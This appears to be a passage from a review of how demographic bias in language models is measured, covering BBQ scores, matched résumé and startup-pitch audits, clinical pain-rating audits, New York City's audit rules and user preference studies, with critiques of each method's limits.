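The clarified questions revealed a bias that barely showed in the ambiguous ones. On ambiguous questions about race and socioeconomic status, Claude Sonnet 4 had a bias score of only 0.02. But when the text contained the answer, the model was right 80% of the time if the answer matched the stereotype and 67% if it contradicted it. All six models were at least 10 points more accurate when the answer matched the stereotype. The paper reports the opposite pattern for race and gender in five of the six models, but that result is unreliable because the column for accuracy on counter-stereotypical questions repeats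 the bias scores exactly.

A model can have high average accuracy and still answer some questions inconsistently. Boufaied and colleagues asked each model 448 of the questions, repeating each question 20 times. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 97% accuracy, but for at least one question, its most common answer appeared in only 55% of the runs.

Developers publish test results in a system card, which describes a new model and its safety tests. Suppose a card lists 99.5% accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions and a bias score of 0.002. These results support the claim that the model almost never guesses from a stereotype when a short multiple-choice question offers "unknown" as an answer. However, the wrong answers still favor the stereotype. Dividing the bias score by the error rate of 0.005 gives 0.4, the difference between the 70% of wrong answers that matched the stereotype and the 30% that went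 against it. To judge the result, readers need to know how many answers named a person, and how accurate the model was on clarified questions when the correct answer matched the stereotype and when it contradicted it.

Even the claim about guessing applies only to similar questions. If a model never names a person in 2,616 independent questions, its true rate is probably below about 0.1%. But BBQ's race and gender questions come from 25 templates. If questions from the same template tend to get the same kind of answer, a model with this result could still fail on about one in nine new templates.

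Parrish and colleagues warned against treating a score near zero as proof that a model is unbiased, and noted that BBQ is unlikely to be valid for very different kinds of text. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the second point. They tested eight models on 12 datasets, including BBQ, and converted the results to fairness scores from 0 to 1. Claude 4 had the best score on BBQ, 0.76, but only 0.28 on a test of legal judgment. Three small Llama models had the worst scores on BBQ and the best on the legal test. A low-performing model can look fair if it does equally badly for everyone, so the Llama models may not be better suited to legal work. But a BBQ score can't replace a fairness test on the task the model will be used for.

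### The case for keeping old tests

The main argument for old tests is that they allow comparisons over time. Nangia and colleagues intended CrowS-Pairs to measure progress, and StereoSet came with a public ranking for future models. Recorded answers to the same questions can still be compared after a model is no longer available. Boufaied and colleagues wanted to use the same six models as an earlier study, but four were unavailable, so they had to choose substitutes.

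An old test can also reveal a new problem in a model, even when passing the test is no longer much evidence of fairness. Models have had years to learn not to guess on BBQ's ambiguous questions, so a new version of a model that starts guessing on them has a problem that its developer should investigate.

Comparisons over time work only if researchers ask the questions in the same way. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave BBQ questions to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 22 formats and ran each format five times. They varied how the answer options appeared, for instance with letters, numbers or bullet points, and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons.

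The format of the test often changed the score. Depending on the format, GLM 4.7 Flash's bias score for age on ambiguous questions ranged from 0.04 to 0.20. In some categories, a change in format could move models from the top of the ranking to the bottom. If a developer reports a score of 0.20 for one version of a model and 0.04 for the next, the whole improvement could come from a change in format.

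The paper also makes the broader claim that format accounts for most of the variation in scores, but its calculation compared format only with chance differences between repeated runs. For the typical model and category, format explained 55% of the variation on clarified questions and 61% on ambiguous ones. With 22 formats and five runs, chance alone would make format appear to explain about 19%. The results show that format usually matters more than rerunning the test, but not that it matters more than the choice of model.

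Some of the reported reversals are also less dramatic than they sound. GLM 4.7 Flash's score for physical appearance on clarified questions ranged from −0.002 to 0.122, which the paper presents as a 57-fold difference with a change of direction. Since −0.002 is practically zero, the model varied between no measurable bias and some bias, not between opposite biases.

A developer who keeps using an old test should use the same format each time, or average over several, and save every answer. Boufaied and colleagues found that studies calculate BBQ's bias score in different ways, so the formula matters too.

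### Observing models in conversation

Tang and colleagues propose studying how models behave in conversation instead of marking their answers. They have two copies of the same model discuss a question from an existing fairness test. They give one copy an identity, such as a Black physician, and the other none. Each copy answers alone, then reads the previous round's answers and answers again. The researchers record how often each copy adopts the other's position after a disagreement.

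The measure is the difference in this rate when only one detail changes, such as "Black" to "White". A model that generally gives in easily would do so in both conditions, so this tendency cancels out. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the answers are right, so it doesn't need an answer key that could become outdated.

The researchers collected 8 million conversations from eight open-weight models, using questions from BBQ and two other tests. They counted a result as consistent only if it was statistically significant on all three tests. Giving a copy of a model a demographic identity consistently made it less likely to change its answer in 10 of 48 combinations of model and identity, and never consistently made it more likely. Most of the 10 involved "Black" or "Older" and came from the Ministral 3 and Qwen3 models.

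In six direct comparisons, copies told that they were Black, older or female held on to their answers more than copies told that they were white, young or male. The researchers also tested whether the copy without an identity reacted to the other copy's identity. Only GLM 4.7 Flash consistently treated two groups differently. It was more willing to adopt the other copy's position when that copy was labelled Black than when it was labelled white. When the other copy played a human, GLM 4.7 Flash was also more willing to adopt its position if it was labelled female rather than male. The one consistent effect in Phi-4 Mini was that learning that the other copy was labelled older made it less receptive when that copy played a human than when it played a human's AI assistant.

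These results are more informative than a single bias score because the same pattern appears with three different sets of questions, which makes it unlikely to be a quirk of one test. But most of the 48 combinations showed no consistent effect, so the results show specific sensitivities in a few models rather than a general bias.

It is also unclear how well the results apply to the way assistants treat people. The copies talked to each other rather than to users, and most of the consistent effects concern how a model behaves when it plays a Black or older person. The identities were explicit, whereas users rarely state theirs. This half of the study did not include the leading commercial assistants.

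The problem of format also applies to the conversations. Tang and colleagues used a single format throughout, with no list of options and with the reasons given before the answer. They argue that any effect of the format cancels out because it applies equally to both identities. This holds if the format raises or lowers both rates by the same amount, but a format could also make a model react more strongly to one identity than to the other. Repeating some of the conversations in several formats would show whether the patterns persist.

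## Matched audits repeated across model versions

In a matched audit, researchers write a case such as a job application and submit it to a model at least twice, changing only a sign of group membership, usually the name. Each case appears once in every group, so the groups are equal in size and have the same qualifications, topics and wording. This rules out the confounding by topic that complicates replay studies. The cases also contain no replies from an older model, so researchers can submit them unchanged to every new model version.

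Economists first used the method on human employers. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, and distinctively White names received about 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a larger experiment, with about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, in which White names had an advantage of 1.6 percentage points.

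### Fourteen models and one set of résumés

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 language models play the role of a hiring manager. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and created four pairs of invented applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model assessed one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

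GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.43. The model rejected about 10% of the applicants with Black names and 8% of those with White names.

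Matching makes this estimate very precise, with a standard error of about 0.15 points, because differences between applicants' qualifications cancel out within each pair. If each group had consisted of different applicants, Gao and colleagues would have needed almost three times as many résumés for the same precision. The four pairs that share each advertisement aren't fully independent, but allowing for this hardly changed the results.

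They also compared men with women, using 48,048 pairs for each of 13 models. The table shows eight of the models. An asterisk marks a gap that is compatible with zero.

| Model | Release | Race gap (White minus Black, points) | Pairs in which the name changed the answer (race test) | Gender gap (men minus women, points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | 9.5% | −5.80 |
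| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | −0.16* | 3.7% | −0.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16* | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | 7.4% | +0.11* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, and seven of those results remained significant after correction for the number of models. On gender, ten of the 12 later models favoured women and two showed no gap. A company that used the GPT-3.5 result to predict a current model's behaviour would therefore usually get the direction wrong, or expect a gap where there is none.

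Names can affect a model's answers even when the race gap is near zero. GPT-5.4 mini answered differently for the two names in more pairs than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but 871 of its differences favoured the White name and 904 the Black one, so they almost cancelled out. Some of these differences may be random, since models can answer the same prompt differently on a second run even at settings meant to prevent this. Gao and colleagues don't report submitting any identical résumé twice, so their data can't separate random differences from reactions to particular names.

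### How much one model from 2023 can show

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model from 2023 in the study. It behaves differently from the 13 later models, but the data don't show whether other models of its time shared its preference. Gao and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues that found no detectable race or gender bias in a small number of models. The résumés in that study also differed in qualifications, which would have made a small bias harder to detect. Researchers could still test other open-weight models from 2023, such as Llama 2, which remain available.

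Even the date of the one old model is uncertain. OpenAI served several versions under the name GPT-3.5-turbo, and the paper doesn't specify which one it used, so that version could be later than May 2023.

The paper also reports that models favouring White names tend to favour men, and suggests that both gaps may have a common cause in training. This pattern also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.31 across all 13 models tested for both, but −0.07 without that model. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, had by far the largest preference for women but no significant race gap.

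Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected and have since moved towards neutrality. This description fits GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini, but not the full set of models. GLM-5.1, the most recent model, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The same company released Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B four months apart, yet their race gaps are 3.01 and 0.16 points. Size, training data or other design choices may matter as much as release date.

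For about half of the models, the overall share of "yes" answers was the same in the race and gender tests, which used the same advertisements and instructions and similar applicants. But gpt-oss-120b accepted 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, and GPT-4o mini accepted 48% and 57%. The paper does not explain these differences. Something besides the names may have changed between the runs, perhaps the company hosting the model or a technical setting. The 32-point change for gpt-oss-120b is more than five times as large as any group gap in the study.

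The names come from the lists used in the 2004 and 2022 experiments. Reusing them makes the results easier to compare with those for human employers, but names that suggested a young applicant in 2004 may now suggest someone too old for an entry-level job. The lists are also famous. The title of the 2004 paper asks whether "Emily and Greg" are more employable than "Lakisha and Jamal", and later models were probably trained on many discussions of it. Some of the reversal could come from models that recognize the names as part of a discrimination test. Repeating the audit with newly chosen names would show whether this recognition affects the results.

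### The same startup pitches thirteen months apart

Gao and colleagues compared models of different ages but did not retest any of them. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran the same audit on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18–19 October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total. Each model played a venture capitalist who reads a short startup pitch, decides whether to invest and names an amount in euros.

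The pitch, for an AI language-learning tool, stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini combined 36 names with six universities, three elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three less prestigious ones in the same countries (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology). The names represented women and men from six groups: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma. Each model judged each of the resulting 216 founders 25 times.

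By September 2026, Facchini could no longer re-audit three of the four original models in the same way. Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired the November 2024 version of Mistral Large, and the platform that served DeepSeek-V3.1 no longer offered it through the type of access used in the audit. Only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name, and OpenAI has since announced that it will shut the model down in January 2027.

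In 2025, GPT-4.1 offered founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders. A year later, the premium was about €13,000, a fall from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The fall is statistically significant if each of the 5,400 requests per run is treated as independent, but not if the analysis accounts for the requests sharing only 36 names. Even with this adjustment, a joint test of all nine measured effects indicates a change (p = 0.005), so the evidence that GPT-4.1's behaviour changed is stronger than the evidence for any particular change.

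In an exploratory analysis, the elite premium appeared to fall only for American universities. Harvard's advantage over Utah shrank from about €29,000 to €18,000, while Oxford's advantage over Sussex stayed near €17,000 and Tsinghua's over Harbin stayed near €5,000. If Facchini had used only British universities, the premium would have looked stable.

The gender result was steadier than the results by origin. GPT-4.1 gave women slightly more than men in both years, by 0.18 and then 0.22 standard deviations, and every other model in the study also favoured women. In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders in all five other origin groups more than White Americans, but a year later only the Roma founders' advantage was still clearly above zero. The French founders' advantage fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. After corrections for shared names and multiple comparisons, none of these individual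 changes is statistically significant.

The origin results are also the least reliable because each group has only three names per gender. In 13 of the 16 model runs, removing a single name reversed the direction of at least one origin gap, though only for gaps of 0.10 standard deviations or less. GPT-4o generated the names, and Facchini did not check whether people associate them with the intended gender or origin. The pronouns in the pitch also indicated gender, but only the name indicated origin. The education result doesn't depend on these associations because the pitch states the university.

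Facchini tried to rule out other explanations for the change in GPT-4.1. The prompts from both years are identical, character for character. However, the 2025 records don't include the model name that OpenAI returned with each answer, so the evidence of which model answered in 2025 comes from the program that sent the requests.

GPT-4.1's elite premium barely moved between the second run and the third, five weeks later, rising from 0.37 to 0.38. But Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, although the fall is uncertain after allowing for shared names. Both changes are larger than GPT-4.1's over a whole year. Facchini repeated each model only once, so the data can't show whether the providers changed something or whether such differences are normal between runs. An auditor who tests a model once a year could easily mistake ordinary variation for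 a trend.

### When a successor replaces the audited model

When a provider retires a model, companies that use it have to switch to another, often a successor from the same provider. Facchini compared each original model with such a successor. The table gives elite founders' average advantage in euros, counting a refusal to invest as zero, and in standard deviations.

| Provider | Original (euros) | Successor (euros) | Original (standard deviations) | Successor (standard deviations) |
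|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12,966 | 24,987 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Google | 32,141 | 21,051 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 31,421 | 75,055 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 24,084 | 19,691 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Whether the premium grew depends on the unit. For OpenAI, it almost doubled in euros but changed little in standard deviations, because GPT-5.6 Sol's amounts vary more. For Mistral, it fell in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the new model's amounts vary much less. Auditors who compare model versions should therefore report the gap in both original and standardized units.

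Every successor differed significantly from its original when all nine effects were considered together. Only DeepSeek's elite premium changed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day, but the other three comparisons span a year, so they can't separate the effect of a new model from other changes over that time.

The preference for elite founders also took a different form in DeepSeek's successor. The original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and the successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the amounts paid would have thought the new model much fairer, although the gap in funding rates had grown almost fivefold.

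A provider can also replace a model without the customer changing anything. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the redirect in its changelog, but the responses did not indicate it. The elite premium was 0.41 standard deviations for the older model in September and 0.61 for the newer one in October.

### A lasting preference and an expired measurement

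From these results, Facchini develops a theory called "evidence anchoring". A bias can be common to a whole class of models, perhaps because they learn from similar text, and can persist when one model replaces another, but a measurement of that bias applies only to one model on one date. It is out of date once the provider changes or retires that model. An auditor in 2025 could have predicted correctly that DeepSeek's next model would also favor elite founders, but not that the funding gap would grow from 7 points to 33.

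The evidence for a lasting preference is good here. Elite founders received more in all 16 runs, which covered ten models from five providers. Facchini also tested six models on six pitches, including ones for a bookkeeping tool and a marketplace for used children's clothes. The preference was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

But elite education is not a protected characteristic, and Facchini doesn't claim that the premium is unfair. The premium served as a test case because it is large and common. Other preferences may not persist in the same way. The French founders' advantage disappeared within a year, and the race gap that Gao and colleagues measured in hiring went in a different direction in GPT-3.5-turbo than in most later models. Someone who finds a bias in an old model therefore has to test several newer models before attributing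 it to the whole class.

Facchini states that the theory took its present form after the first two rounds of data collection, so those rounds can illustrate the theory but can't independently test it. The only prediction Facchini recorded before the third round was that elite founders would be favoured on all six pitches, in a plan that was dated but not publicly registered. A stronger test would be to predict which demographic gaps will persist in models that don't exist yet.

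The claim that measurements expire needs less statistical support, because the providers' own documents record model retirements and replacements. Facchini reviewed the documents of six companies and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral each have a general policy of six months' notice before a shutdown, but gave about three months for the models in this study. Anthropic promises 60 days, and Google states no minimum for stable versions. A provider can therefore shut down an audited model with only a few months' warning, even if an organization planned to use the audit result for a year.

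### A narrow clinical task

The same method can produce a reassuring result. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations (for example, with and without extended reasoning). The models read short descriptions of patients in pain, rated the pain from 0 to 10 and decided on opioid treatment. Each case appeared with eight identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. The researchers either stated the identity or signalled it with a name.

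None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. For pain ratings on 50 clinician-written cases, the results also ruled out a gap of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons. When the researchers corrected only within each model and type of test, six differences were significant, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest difference in treatment was about 10 percentage points, in how often one DeepSeek configuration offered opioids to Black men.

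The opioid decisions do less to rule out a real gap. The part of the study with only six cases could not exclude differences of about 20 points. On the 50 clinician-written cases, nine of 17 configurations offered opioids to the White male patient at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer them more often to anyone else. As with saturated tests, a task that hardly allows a difference can produce similar results across patients.

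In a pilot version, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied it every time, and the other two copied it in 61% and 83% of their answers. The groups received almost identical ratings, but the models had barely assessed the patients. Young and Matthews removed the patients' ratings before the main tests.

The researchers also used more than one name per group, which prevented a misleading result. Gemma 3 rated the pain of a patient called Greg Baker slightly lower than that of patients with any of the 15 other names. If he had been the only White man in the test, the model would have seemed to rate White men's pain lower than every other group's. But the second White man, Todd Walsh, received ratings similar to everyone else's. The difference for Baker was only about a tenth of a point, and the researchers didn't test it formally, but audits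 of current models often report differences this small.

The choice of model and settings affected the recommended treatment far more than the patient's identity did. One configuration recommended the high opioid dose for the White male patient in 6% of its answers, while another did so in 93%. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when a commercial host ran it at higher numerical precision than when the researchers ran a compressed copy themselves. The software and prompt format also differed, so precision may not be the cause. Either way, a hospital that runs a compressed copy can't rely on an audit of the hosted version.

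Earlier research on the same clinician-written cases found unequal treatment by GPT-2 and GPT-3. Young and Matthews think later training removed the most direct form of this bias, which is plausible but untested, since their study included neither model. They also stress that their result applies to the task, not to the models in general. Other researchers have found name bias in some of the same model families on different tasks.

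### Five GPT versions asked to invent people

*When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) found no steady improvement across model versions. The study asked 12 models to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles", each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest, and collected 10,000 profiles per model. Every version gets the same task, but this isn't a matched audit because the model invents the people as well as their circumstances.

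The researchers measured how strongly each of four identity characteristics predicted each of four social ones. Gender and occupation, for example, would score 0 if a model assigned each occupation, such as engineer, to women and men equally often. They scaled the scores so that values above 1 indicate a very strong association, then averaged them across all 16 combinations.

| Model | Average association | Gender and education | Ethnicity and occupation |
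|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 1.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.37 |

The average fell until GPT-4o and then rose, and GPT-5 had the strongest associations of the five models. Compared with GPT-3.5, though, GPT-5 linked gender with education slightly less and ethnicity with occupation considerably more. Cao and colleagues conclude that organizations should treat every model upgrade as a possible fairness risk and audit before and after it.

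That advice is sound, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more harmful stereotypes. The measure counts any association, including one that contradicts a stereotype. GPT-5 gave 22% of the lesbian characters jobs in information technology, for example, while earlier GPT models rarely did. The researchers also used GPT-5 to sort the models' job titles and other terms into categories, which people then checked. A different sorting could change the scores, perhaps more for some models than for others.

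GPT-5.4 mini had no significant race or gender gap when it judged résumés, while GPT-5 strongly linked ethnicity with occupation when it invented characters. These results don't contradict each other, because the models and tasks were different. A company therefore can't cite the hiring result as evidence that its provider's newer models are fairer when they invent characters for a training course.

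### How long an audit stays valid in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, limits how long a bias audit remains valid for automated tools that substantially help employers assess applicants or candidates for promotion. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an official FAQ from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The rule itself, in DCWP's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, also bars an employer from continuing to use a tool once the latest audit is more than a year old.

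An audit is valid for one year from the date it was done. According to DCWP, the law has no specific requirement about the period the data cover, although the published summary should explain any limit on that period. An audit from December 2026 could therefore use hiring decisions from 2024 and remain valid until December 2027. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data and the date the employer began using the tool. It doesn't have to include the version of an underlying language model.

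Facchini's study covers investment, which this law does not regulate, but its timeline shows how an audit result could remain valid after the audited models have changed. If an auditor had approved the four original models on 14 September 2025 under a similar one-year rule, the result would have been valid until September 2026. By 1 June 2026, three of the four were no longer available in the same form. DCWP's answers don't address what happens when a provider replaces the model inside a tool that otherwise stays the same.

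Facchini proposes that a change of model should trigger a new audit and that providers should identify the model version in every response. Both steps would help with announced replacements such as Google's, but they would miss a change like Claude Fable 5.1's, which occurred while the reported model name stayed the same. To detect changes like that, an employer could submit a small set of matched applications every week and order a full audit when the results fall outside their usual range.

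The law also normally requires auditors to use historical data, which are records from actual use of the tool. Employers may combine their records with those of others that use the same tool. Auditors may use test data only if there are too few historical data for a statistically significant audit, and DCWP has not defined how many are enough. Matched résumés would count as test data, so a large employer normally couldn't meet the requirement with an audit like that of Gao and colleagues, though it could run one in addition.

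Historical records show how the tool treated real applicants, which matched résumés can't do. But the required calculation compares the groups' selection or scoring rates without adjusting for qualifications, so differences in qualifications can confound the comparison. If the provider replaced the model during the period the records cover, the rates also combine results from two models, and gaps in opposite directions could cancel out.

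DCWP also prohibits auditors from guessing applicants' sex or ethnicity, such as from their names. This avoids misclassifying people, but applicants who don't state their group fall into an "unknown" category. A matched audit doesn't have this problem because the researchers assign the groups themselves.

The law lets an auditor leave a category out of the required calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but precision depends on the number of people in a category, not their share. The table uses the earlier formula, with a selection rate of 50%, to compare a category at about the 2% threshold with one that makes up half of the applicants.

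| Applicants in the audit | People in the small category | Required in the calculations? | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | Yes | 58 |
| 10,000 | 199 | No | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1,999 | No | 3 |

A small employer must report a rate for six people, which is almost useless for judging fairness, while a large one may omit nearly 2,000 people whose treatment it could measure well. Auditors can still include the larger groups, because the rule only sets a minimum. A threshold based on the number of people would better fit the rule's apparent purpose.

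The law requires employers to publish the results but not to act on them. Separate anti-discrimination laws determine whether they may continue to use the tool. A valid audit in New York therefore means that an auditor made the calculations within the past year, not that the tool passed a fairness test.

### What names and invented cases leave out

A matched audit controls for group size and case details, but its result still depends on how well the names represent each group. A name can also suggest age, social class or region, and many people have names that reveal little about their group. Few Black Americans, for example, are called Lakisha or Jamal. If a model reacts only to such names, the audit overstates the gap for Black applicants in general.

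A name can also be too weak a signal. In the earlier comparison of cues, a name in a model's background instructions produced far fewer differences than real conversation histories. Real résumés contain many other signs of group membership, such as schools, clubs, languages and addresses. An employer that removes names before screening might conclude from a name-based audit that it has solved the problem, even though the model can still react to these other signs.

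The tasks are also simpler than the decisions they represent. Gao and colleagues gave each model the employer, job title, location and date of the advertisement, but not the job description, and allowed a one-word answer. The models judged one applicant at a time, whereas recruiters often choose among several. Young and Matthews point out that in the earlier audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, whether applicants were rated or ranked affected the results about as much as demographic differences did. Studies that vary names in real ChatGPT requests avoid invented tasks but still rely on names.

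An employer could make the test more realistic by sending matched applications through its own screening system, with its own instructions, job descriptions and model version. Both applications would still have the same wording, so the test would miss any gap that arises because women and men describe the same experience differently.

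## Newly recruited people and records of live use

Researchers need new conversations to find out how well a current model serves people who write in their own way about their own concerns. They can recruit people who report their own age or ethnicity, or a provider can study its logs, the records of how people use its live product. Logs contain many more conversations but rarely include reliable information about who the users are.

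### People in 22 groups compare 28 models

For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the UK and the US to compare 28 models. They work for Prolific, the company that also supplied PRISM's participants, and call their method HUMAINE. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, the participant picked the better model or declared a tie, first on each of four qualities, such as communication style, and then overall.

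The researchers recruited people in 22 strata, groups that a study fills separately so that each is large enough to analyse. The strata were three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political groups in the US and five in the UK. Each stratum supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the sample is close to balanced. The strata overlap, because a 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three of them. The 119,890 judgments amount to about 24,000 comparisons, barely more than one per person, so repeated answers from the same people are a much smaller problem than in PRISM.

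To rank the models, Petrova and colleagues estimated a skill score for each one, with adjustments for participants' age, ethnicity and politics. Suppose model A's adjusted skill exceeds model B's by η for a particular participant. The probabilities of the three outcomes are then

A wins: e^η ÷ Z

Tie: ν ÷ Z

B wins: e^(−η) ÷ Z

where ν determines how common ties are and Z is the sum of the three numerators. With ν = 0.22, two equally good models tie about 10% of the time. If A has an advantage of 0.2, it wins 54% of comparisons and loses 36%.

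The researchers weight each group's adjustment by the group's share of the population so that the ranking represents the population as a whole. Suppose a model gains 0.3 among people under 35, who make up 30% of adults, and loses 0.3 among people aged 55 and over, who make up 40%. Its age adjustment for the whole population is 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.3 = −0.03, before a scaling step that applies to every model. The paper describes all the weights as census data, although neither country's census collects data on which party people support.

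Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age divided the participants most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK. Among those aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

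Ranks can make small differences look large. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a tiny change in skill could move one of them several places. The paper doesn't report how far ranks would shift by chance if the age groups really agreed. Shuffling the participants' ages and repeating the analysis would show this. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the same method produced shifts only about half as large for ethnicity and politics.

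Each stratum also holds less information about any single model than its size suggests, because the 28 models share the comparisons. An average model appears in only 132 to 188 comparisons per stratum. By the earlier formula, the minimum detectable difference in its win rate between two strata is about 14 to 17 points. Groups defined by a combination of characteristics are smaller still. For example, only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK, so their estimated tie rate has a standard error of about 6 points.

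### Why preference is not equal treatment

HUMAINE's rankings can't show whether older people get worse answers than younger people. Each participant compares two models with each other, so the rankings reflect only differences between models. If all 28 models misunderstood older participants more often, and to the same degree, the rankings would not change.

Age groups may also rank models differently without anyone receiving worse service. Younger people may like Magistral's style, or they may have asked about subjects it handles well. Participants chose their own topics, and the analysis doesn't compare age groups within a topic. It also doesn't cover gender, education or income.

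Participants also can't easily judge fairness themselves. They declared a tie 65% of the time on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom reveal these qualities. And a person who sees only one conversation can't tell whether someone from another group got better advice.

The conversations are new but not quite natural, because every message goes to both models. A correction meant for one also reaches the other, which may not have made the mistake. Replaying later messages from old conversations causes a worse version of this problem.

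Population weights correct the share of older people in the results, but not the ways older people on Prolific differ from others their age. A 75-year-old who does paid tasks online is probably more comfortable with computers than most 75-year-olds. HUMAINE's oldest group begins at 55. The sample also leaves out people who rarely go online and everyone outside the two countries.

The leading models in the paper date from 2025. The researchers add new models to a public leaderboard, but each addition needs new participants. A session took about 15 minutes and paid £9 an hour, so by a rough calculation participants received £54,000 for 24,000 comparisons.

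### Real requests with only the name changed

OpenAI can test its models on requests that people have already sent to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024; published at a conference in 2025) studies fairness towards the person using a chatbot, rather than towards people whom the chatbot assesses for someone else.

Ordinary requests differ greatly from those in most audits. When the researchers mixed ChatGPT requests with prompts about decisions such as loan approvals, an algorithm separated the two kinds almost perfectly. People more often ask ChatGPT to help with their own résumé than to screen other people's, so a hiring audit is poor evidence about how the assistant treats its users.

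Eloundou and colleagues had six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, answer the first messages of real conversations again with different user names stored in the background. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a user's name in about 15% of chats. The gender comparison used 30 common American names, and the race comparison used 40 names for each combination of two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). The researchers classified about a million requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, but about two thirds did not fit any of them.

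GPT-4o graded the replies in pairs, one written for a woman's name and one for a man's, without being told which was which. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, in which direction. The researchers subtracted the rate of pairs that went against the stereotype from the rate that followed it. This removes differences that arise only because a model can answer the same question in several ways.

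One request asked for simple "ece" projects, where "ece" can mean either early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. With the name Anthony, about 95% of the replies were about engineering, but with Ashley only about half were. If the grader marked every mismatched pair as harmful, 47.5% of pairs would follow the stereotype (0.5 × 0.95) and 2.5% would reverse it (0.5 × 0.05). The score is the difference between the two, which would be 45%.

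To check the grader, the researchers recruited people through Prolific and had 40 people judge each of about 50 pairs per comparison. The correlation between GPT-4o's grades and people's average ratings was 0.86 for gender. For race, it was 0.75 for Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. With 50 pairs, the 95% interval for the 0.34 correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.56. The paper concludes that graders from other companies did not agree substantially better with people, but Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.69 on the Hispanic–White comparison. The racial results therefore deserve much less confidence than the gender results.

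### Small average effects and the role of training

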